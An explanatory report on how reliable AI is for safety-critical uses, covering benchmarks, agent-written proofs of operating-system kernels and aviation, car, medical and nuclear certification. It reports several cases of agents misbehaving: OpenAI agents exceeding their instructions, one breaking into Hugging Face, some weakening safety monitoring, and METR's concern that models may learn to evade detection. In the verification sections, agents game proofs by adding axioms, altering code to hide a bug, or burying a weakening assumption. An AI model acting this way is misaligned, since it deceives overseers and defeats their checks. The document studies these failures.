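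In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. It reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

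Companies' own records show lower success than the benchmarks suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 to 46 per cent, but more than half of attempts still failed. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

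Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Part of the gap may arise because the extrapolations start from a general index of capability. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy ones.

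### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A component that reports when it doesn't know the answer is much easier to make safe than one that guesses, because the system can hand the question to a person. The research firm Artificial Analysis tests this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

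wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model answers correctly. The table combines the firm's current results with figures it published in October and November 2026.

| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
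| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Knowing more facts does not make a model more willing to admit ignorance. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79 per cent of the questions right. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12 per cent wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right, rather than admitting ignorance. For LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, that share is only 8 per cent.

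Users may care more about the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. A model that knew only half of the answers but had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would answer 2 per cent of the questions wrongly, compared with 12 per cent for Fable. A hospital might prefer that model even though it would decline to answer nearly half of the questions. The test measures recall, so a model may do better in practice if it can look up facts.

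Results on this test have improved markedly. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026 the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17 per cent and the best accuracy was 57 per cent. The best results on all three measures have improved since then, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. However, no single model combines Fable's accuracy with Gemini's low hallucination rate, so a buyer has to choose between them.

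OpenAI publishes hallucination rates from its own testing, but these are less settled. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement that OpenAI changed the model's rate from 4.2 to 2 per cent on the day of its release in September 2026. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate. The newer model did much better in both versions, but a safety engineer could hardly use a figure that halved within a day.

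### What developers say about critical uses

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, including in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the guardrails such weapons would need did not exist. He did not object to the weapons on principle and thought they might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

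The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under-secretary of war, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the armed forces. In the published replies, officials attacked Amodei's motives and his right to set conditions, but did not claim that the models were reliable enough.

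Amodei's judgment deserves some weight because he knows the models well and risked losing a large customer. But he gave no failure rate and did not say what rate would be acceptable, so nobody can tell from his statement how far the models fell short or whether those released since are reliable enough.

AI in a weapon or a medical device also has to stay within its instructions. OpenAI has disclosed a series of cases in 2026 in which its agents exceeded theirs, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and records whether the agent goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

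This is a large improvement, but by the rule for clean records, even 1,000 trials without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of up to three violations per 1,000 such tasks. The test also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI already knew about. In October, a month after Astra's release, ABC News reported two further cases that OpenAI had described, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

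METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and outside testers can't rule that out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

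## Can AI write software that is proved correct?

Engineers can rely on a program without trusting the agent that wrote it. They can ask the agent for a proof that the program is correct, and check the proof with another program they trust.

The engineers first write a formal specification, one in mathematical notation. The agent then searches for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker, a small program that people wrote and examined closely, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. If the agent guesses badly, the check fails and the agent tries again. This satisfies Parnas's rule that the correctness of the result must not depend on a heuristic making good choices.

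Interest in this design has grown because agents write code faster than people can review it. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, points out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) that Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used security library, survived two years of code review. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann writes in *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) that he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

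### The larger of two numbers

Suppose we want a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one. If m is the number it returns, the specification has three conditions:

1. m ≥ a
2. m ≥ b
3. m = a or m = b

An agent proposes code that returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. The claim it has to prove, called the proof obligation, is that m meets all three conditions for every a and b. The code has two branches, so the proof has two cases.

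| Condition | If a ≥ b, m is a | Otherwise b > a, and m is b |
|---|---|---|
| m ≥ a | a ≥ a, always true | b ≥ a, because b > a |
| m ≥ b | a ≥ b, true in this case | b ≥ b, always true |
| m = a or m = b | a = a, always true | b = b, always true |

These six steps cover every pair of numbers, whereas testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would take centuries. If the agent had written "if a ≤ b, return a" by mistake, it would have had to prove that a ≥ b whenever a ≤ b. That is false, so the checker would have rejected any proof the agent tried.

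If the engineers forget the third condition, the checker will accept a proof that a useless program is correct. The program could ignore its inputs and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in an ordinary 32-bit integer, and still meet the other two conditions. If the controller at the crossroads used this function to choose the longer of two red intervals, in seconds, the lights would stay red for about 68 years.

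### Parnas's objections and the first verified kernel

Parnas devoted one of his 1985 essays to program proofs. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did easily defined mathematical tasks. The most practical techniques could not handle programs that do several things at once. He had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and it made very unrealistic assumptions. He trusted proofs that were short, polished and carefully read, but he expected a proof of missile-defence software to be long, complex and read only by its author. Finally, nobody had a trustworthy specification for that software.

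In 2009 an Australian team overcame the limit on size by proving the correctness of a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The team proved that seL4's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires, which implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes. As far as the team knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel (Klein, 2009).

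The proof covered 7,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, according to the research group, Trustworthy Systems. The team wrote it by hand and checked it with the program Isabelle. The project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and much new research. The proof left out the kernel's 600 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled binary and to the rules for what each program may access.

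According to slides by Heiser (2009), a member of the team, testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found 160 more in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification itself. A failed proof can therefore reveal a mistake in the specification, but only if the mistake conflicts with something else in the project.

### A kernel proved by agents

In 2026 Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they planned the work and had Anthropic's Claude Code write the proofs for the checker Rocq.

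| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Program verified | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, by hand | 1.27 million lines, by agents |
| Effort | About 25 person-years | Two researchers, 102 days |
| Processors running at once | One | Eight |
| Boot and assembly code | Not covered | Covered |

The comparison of effort somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the seL4 team had to invent methods that later projects could build on. But the difference is still very large. The agents' subscriptions cost less than 3,000 dollars, and renting computers cost extra.

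One of the theorems is that if a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages on the screen. This holds for every order in which eight processors might carry out their steps, and the system still works correctly after a power cut at any moment. The theorem therefore answers Parnas's objection about concurrency and part of his objection about hardware failure, though it doesn't cover a faulty memory chip.

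The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel. In one, when a program reused another program's old memory, the processor could keep executing leftover instructions from the earlier program.

The agents also made the proof easy to maintain. Any change to the kernel's source code moves addresses throughout the compiled program and breaks proofs that mention them. The researchers changed the kernel 26 times, and an agent typically repaired the proofs in about 35 minutes, although one change took 12 hours. Agents could therefore make it much easier for engineers to follow the National Research Council's rule of re-examining the evidence after every modification.

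The agents needed a lot of guidance, and the researchers typed 6,058 prompts to provide it. They found the agents good at filling in proofs but bad at inventing the abstractions that keep a proof manageable. Several times an agent spent days producing more and more lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and restate the problem.

### How often do agents succeed?

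The benchmark in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what agents can do without such help. It contains 43 real software projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. For each project, an agent had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they met every specification.

| Agent's model | Projects completely proved, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 |
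| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 63 per cent of the projects, and on the hardest projects it proved none. The specifications it left unproved tended to depend on facts about the whole project, which it would have had to discover and prove first. Two of the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have helped them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

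These agents were general coding tools. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that such tools now write proofs better than systems built for that purpose.

Agents also try to cheat. Ye and colleagues' grader rejected the best agent's work for cheating on 14 per cent of the specifications it failed to prove. An agent can cheat by adding an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof, to make the hard part trivial. During the xv6 project, an agent that could not prove one function correct changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Engineers therefore have to check which axioms a proof uses and that nobody has altered the specification. They can automate both checks. David Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that tests are easier to cheat, because a program only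 has to give the right answers in the cases tested.

### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Nobody has read the 1.27 million lines of the xv6 proof, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich say nobody needs to, because a proof checker verifies every line with the same rigor. This is the best answer to Parnas's objection about long proofs, which assumed that a proof's reliability comes from its readers.

People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on. For the theorem about the screen, these come to 4,627 lines, plus a 21,212-line processor model that a tool translated from an existing description. Together they are less than 2 per cent of the project.

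A bug in the checker could still cause it to accept a false proof. The researchers reduced that risk by having an agent translate the whole development into Lean, which has a separate checker that accepted the translated proof. In the process, the agent found a bug in the tool that translates the processor model into Lean.

Proof checkers are also used in research mathematics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The argument fills six papers, and the main result is proved in Lean. A mathematician can confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture without working through all six papers.

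### The objection that survives

Parnas's objection about specifications is still strong, because engineers seldom have a settled statement of what their software should do, whereas topologists agree on what the Poincaré conjecture means.

In the xv6 project, the checker accepted a theorem that the file system survives crashes. But the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so a crash could never damage anything. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished, and they then proved a proper version of the theorem.

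Even the final theorem only limits what the system may print. A computer that never printed anything would satisfy it, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it does respond. They didn't prove that one program can't spy on another.

Other projects have found similar gaps. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and proved security software, but one correct proof missed a fault because nobody had specified the relevant property. Only weaker checks, such as tests and human review of the specifications, can catch such a fault. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, some agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove. This was legitimate because the specifications set no speed requirement, but a flight computer has to produce the right answer in time to use it.

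Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the standard model of the processor when they couldn't complete a proof about memory. They then ran 77 tests on an emulator and two processor designs, and found 35 differences from their model. For instance, the model assumed that the disk handles requests in the order they arrive, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. These are errors in the domain knowledge D in the formula D, S ⊢ R, and the researchers had to find most of them by observation.

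In *AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025), Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, puts the specification at the centre of his case for combining AI with proof. The essay appeared in Communications of the ACM in June 2026. Meyer mocks the promise that people will "just" state what they need and let AI write the code, because stating what they need is requirements engineering, one of the hardest parts of software development. Human programmers use common sense to fill the gaps in a vague specification, so he warns that requirements that were good enough for them may not be good enough when AI writes the code.

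Meyer wants AI to propose parts of the specification as well as the code, while proof tools check at each step that the two agree and people apply their judgment. He admits that AI can then hallucinate the specification too. If one model wrote both, their agreement is weak evidence that the software is right. An agent that confuses seconds with tenths of a second might specify an all-red interval of three tenths of a second, write code that provides it, and prove that the code meets the specification. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes agents that draft specifications for C programs, and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) is a benchmark for how well agents write specifications. Someone who knows the crossroads still has to check what the agents write.

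Meyer expects the greatest benefit in business software, and thinks that developers of life-critical systems will probably always do things their own way. The xv6 result suggests he may be too cautious about life-critical systems. A small kernel or traffic-light controller has a fairly clear specification, and a mistake in one is serious enough to justify the work of proving it correct.

### Proving how an AI system behaves

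Once an agent has written a program, the city can install the program without the agent. All the proofs so far are about ordinary code of this kind. If an agent proved that the code running the crossroads camera's neural network was correct, the city would know that the computer does the network's arithmetic correctly, but the network could still miss motorcycles.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get guarantees about the AI itself in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

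- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, for example by limiting the probability of a harmful one
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

The world model plays the part of D, and the safety specification the part of R.

For example, suppose a learned controller keeps a drone away from a wall. According to the world model, the drone moves one metre away from the wall each second with probability 0.8 and one metre closer with probability 0.2. The specification is that a drone starting 10 metres away must have less than a one in a million chance of ever hitting the wall. Simulating every possible flight would take forever, but the verifier can check a short certificate instead. Give each distance n the danger score

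V(n) = (1/4)ⁿ

The score is 1 at the wall. One second later, the average score is

0.8 × (1/4)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.2 × (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/4)ⁿ

so on average it never rises. A standard theorem then shows that the chance of ever reaching a score of 1 is no greater than the starting score, here (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in 1,050,000. Certificates for real systems are much harder to find, and the function may itself be a neural network. But checking one is far cheaper than finding one, so AI can do the searching, as Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), a programme thesis from May 2026.

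The objection to world models is that they can be wrong, which makes even an error-free proof unreliable. In the same example, if gusts push the drone towards the wall with probability 0.3 instead of the model's 0.2, its real chance of hitting the wall is about one in 4,800, over 200 times what the specification allows. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of people or living cells detailed enough to prove strong claims about the threats that worry people most. Engineers also can't measure how a whole society will react to a new AI system the way they can measure gusts.

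The safety specification for a general-purpose AI is just as hard to write. "Don't hit the wall" is a clear requirement, but nobody has a formula for "do no harm". Ammann acknowledges that such specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and wants the people affected to have a say in those choices.

Scale is another problem, since verifiers can prove only limited claims about networks, mostly small ones. The Simplex design avoids the need to prove the whole network correct, but the proof still depends on the world model.

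### What became of the British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate the idea in a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check what it does.

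In November 2025 the programme dropped an £18 million track for developing specialised AI systems, because ordinary frontier models were learning the necessary skills anyway. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI's rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

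ARIA now spends mainly on tools for writing and checking proofs, and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announces £20 million for teams that use AI to build critical components with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week sprints. Each team building a component can receive between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and a separate team then attacks the result with AI tools. Ammann notes that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks in an earlier American programme, even aboard a crewed helicopter.

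For now, the programme concentrates on proving ordinary code correct. Ammann still hopes to move on to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, some controlled by neural networks, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

Some advocates think secure infrastructure is a large part of the answer to dangerous AI. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argued in a comment on the forum LessWrong that formally verified techniques could make infrastructure so secure that even malicious AI systems could not cause harm. Such techniques can prevent some attacks. For example, a verified firewall at a waterworks could block every message that its specification forbids, but it would not stop an AI from persuading an authorised employee to send a harmful message that the specification allows.

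## What do certifiers and regulators accept?

If an agent writes the code for a traffic-light controller and a trusted checker accepts its proof, a regulator has little reason to care that AI wrote it. Similarly, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says an AI tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output unchecked. Regulators find it harder to decide about learned components in the finished product, such as the crossroads camera.

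Many of these products already fall under a standard. In July 2025 an engineer wrote to a mailing list on system safety that language models were inexorably replacing ordinary code in safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that this was quite unlike the world he knew, where standards govern safety-critical code: DO-178C in aircraft, ISO 26262 in cars and IEC 61508 in industrial plants. What regulators accept under these standards and related laws varies considerably by industry.

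| Sector | Who decides before use | Accepted so far | Not currently accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US and EU | The FAA or EASA | A way to approve a network that suggests cruising altitudes | Learned components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic |
| Cars, US | The manufacturer, though some states also require permits | Driverless taxis in several cities | Waymo's cars on California's freeways, which the state had allowed until November 2026 |
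| Medical devices, US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | More than 1,200 devices, mostly for reading scans | Significant changes that nobody has reviewed |
| Nuclear plants, US | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | AI outside the safety systems, such as document search | AI in control of a reactor's safety systems |

### Aircraft

Aviation's conventional rules require developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a trained parameter. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, engineers can't rely on traditional design assurance to show that machine-learning systems are safe. But Ford, who described the first learned component that Collins Aerospace took to the FAA, said in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." He would verify each feature by its behaviour and its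 effect on safety, however engineers had built it.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA wanted general guidance before it approved anything, while the FAA prefers to work through real applications one at a time and write general rules later.

Collins's component, one of those applications, is a small neural network that replaces a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude. Collins chose it because little could go wrong. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any safety effect. Collins described the network, its intended conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then agreed in writing what evidence would satisfy its rules, and did not relax them because the network was a small part of a larger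 product.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends introducing AI first in functions where failures matter least. Approvals will go to "learned" systems, whose parameters are frozen, before "learning" systems, which change in service. The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility has to stay with its designers.

### Learning assurance

EASA's method, called learning assurance, grew out of joint research with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

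Suppose a company trains a network to suggest cruising altitudes from an aircraft's weight, the wind and the air temperature. It would have to do roughly the following:

1. Write down what the network must do, how accurately, and over what range of weights and weather.
2. Collect data that cover that range, check the labels, and keep the training and test data apart.
3. Train the network on the ground, freeze it, and record enough to trace exactly how that version came about.
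4. Test it on independent data and put a limit on how much worse it could do on new data.
5. Move it to the aircraft's computer and show that the move hasn't made it worse.
6. Record data in service, so that someone can spot a decline or investigate an accident.

The fourth step is the most difficult. One simple limit, which holds with 95 per cent confidence, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

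where n is the number of independent test cases. If the network gives bad advice in 0.5 per cent of 10,000 cases, its true rate is at most about 1.7 per cent. Getting the margin down to a tenth of a percentage point would take 1.5 million cases. The formula also assumes that the flights resemble the test data, so it offers no protection against distribution shift. That is why EASA puts so much weight on the second step.

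EASA also requires explanations that suit the people using them. Pilots need to understand advice well enough to judge it, and engineers need to be able to investigate a failure. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### Why the line falls below level B

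EASA has said it will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and will accept only supervised learning done before the aircraft flies. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these restrictions to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance methods.

The rule for clean records shows how much harder that experience is to get at the higher levels. The last column of the table assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

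| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

An airline could plausibly collect enough evidence for level C from operation alone. It couldn't collect enough for level B, so the developers would have to understand the component well enough to justify the rest of the claim.

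Published research has reached about the same limit. Christensen and colleagues report that engineers have fitted learned components, such as one that recognises runway signs, into conventional assurance up to level C, but that the standard methods are insufficient above that level. Aviation's conventional rules may offer a way round this, because they let designers put one part at level A and another at level C if a catastrophe would require both to fail independently. A Simplex design with a verified monitor and a learned controller might qualify if engineers could show that the two are independent.

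The industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has the same limit. A joint committee, set up in 2019 by the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, is writing it. The first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee's members could not agree on guidance for A and B.

ARP6983 / ED-324 is also late. In mid-2025 EUROCAE planned to publish it by the end of that year. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting on 7 December and supporting documents to follow in mid-2027. The title has also become more modest, changing from "process standard" to "guidelines" in 2025 and now to "considerations".

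The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft says too much about how developers should work and too little about how to evaluate the trained network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the conditions of use. Experience with conventional software gives this view some support, since the stricter level A process hasn't visibly left fewer defects than level B. But a network's test results mean little unless somebody controlled the data behind them, so a certifier needs evidence about both the development process and the trained network.

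European rules are further along than the standard but not finished. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed requirements for AI, covering systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that may operate with no person present, though such guidance is exploratory and doesn't approve anything.

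Approvals have taken longer than companies hoped. Daedalean built a network that helps a single pilot by spotting other aircraft in camera images. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected to have it certified by early 2025. In mid-2025, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both agencies, a step that comes before certification itself. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. No learned component is publicly known to have approval for a level A or B function.

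### Cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes safety standards and can order a recall, but it doesn't approve cars before sale, and no federal standard tests how well software drives. This is a large part of why Waymo could drive hundreds of millions of driverless miles while people in aviation were still debating altitude advice. European authorities do approve each type of vehicle before sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the standard at the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than Waymo's comparison with an average that includes drunk drivers.

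Most of the detailed engineering is in voluntary standards. Four matter most for learned components, and each covers something the others leave out. Suppose a self-driving car hits a motorcycle.

| Standard | What it adds | A cause of the crash that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Hazards from parts that malfunction | A loose connector blacks out the camera |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, and from foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides the motorcycle from a healthy camera |
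| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Requirements, data, training and monitoring for AI components | The training pictures included few motorcycles at dusk |
| UL 4600 (2020) | A safety case for a vehicle with no human driver | Nobody considered what the car should do when it can't see well |

ISO 26262 ranks each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could still prevent the accident. A network that misses a motorcycle because of its training has not malfunctioned under this standard, so carmakers needed ISO 21448. That standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazards safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can. Under ISO 21448, the Uber crash in Tempe involved both an inadequate function, because the software discarded its tracking history,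 and foreseeable misuse, because the operator was using a phone.

UL 4600 is mainly a long list of subjects that the company's safety case must address. It calls for an independent assessor, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no specific tests. The company must also choose measurements that would show, once the car is on the road, whether any of its claims was wrong. The car's performance in the freeway construction zones would have been a good thing to measure.

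### Medicine

The FDA has let far more learned components into use than any aviation authority. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,247 by July 2025, and about three quarters of them were for radiology. Most were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker therefore may not need a new clinical trial. In many cases a doctor also looks at the scan.

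The FDA asked for more evidence when no doctor would check the system's decision. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides by itself whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. Under targets set beforehand, it had to show that it could detect more than 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of those without. It detected 87 per cent and correctly cleared 91 per cent. Daniel Berry proposed this kind of specification for AI, and a regulator accepted it for an autonomous diagnosis. The device still misses about one in eight patients with the disease. An airline could never accept that failure rate for an engine control, but many diabetic patients otherwise go without an eye examination.

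Device makers also want to retrain their networks after approval. A significant change ordinarily needs a new review, and the software recalls of the 1990s show why. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan lists the changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks.

For example, the maker of a network that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new models of scanner. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a locked set of test scans, with a separate minimum for each scanner, before any hospital receives it. If a version falls short, the old one stays in use. This is a sensible compromise between freezing a network for ever and letting the maker change it at will. But D'Amour and colleagues' retina experiment showed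 that retrained copies of a network can pass the same test and still perform differently on equipment the test left out.

Some medical software has not faced this scrutiny. Epic's sepsis program reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in 2024, and it was made by another company.

On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then reviews only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

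If the first 100 prescriptions include no serious mistake, Utah can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 per cent. After 500 without one, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. This may be enough for acne creams, because the short list of drugs limits the damage whatever the AI chooses, but the same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy. The stages also depend on physicians catching mistakes, and a physician who has approved 90 sound prescriptions in a row may not read the next ten very closely. Someone should decide in advance how many bad prescriptions would stop the loosening of oversight.

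### Nuclear power

The NRC has mostly been working out what its rules fail to cover. In 2024 the Southwest Research Institute reviewed the Commission's regulatory guides on its behalf, looking for places where AI wouldn't fit. For example, some guides assume that a person will carry out an action, and others set conditions for critical software that a learned component can't meet in the usual way. Identifying these gaps doesn't mean that the NRC intends to fill them by allowing AI.

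In the same year, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint advice that sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. A program that suggests pump inspection times for an engineer to confirm scores low on both. The plants have started with low-scoring uses. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff began using generative AI to search technical documents.

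### What a safety case looks like

British nuclear operators must hold a safety case, and the UL 4600 standard also requires one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

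For the crossroads, part of a case might read:

- **Claim:** in daylight and rain, the camera misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the vehicles still in the junction when a light is due to change.
- **Evidence:** engineers compared the camera with a wire loop in the road for 3,000 such vehicles, and it missed none.
- **Argument:** if the true rate were one in 1,000 or worse, a clean result over 3,000 independent vehicles would have at most a 5 per cent chance of happening.

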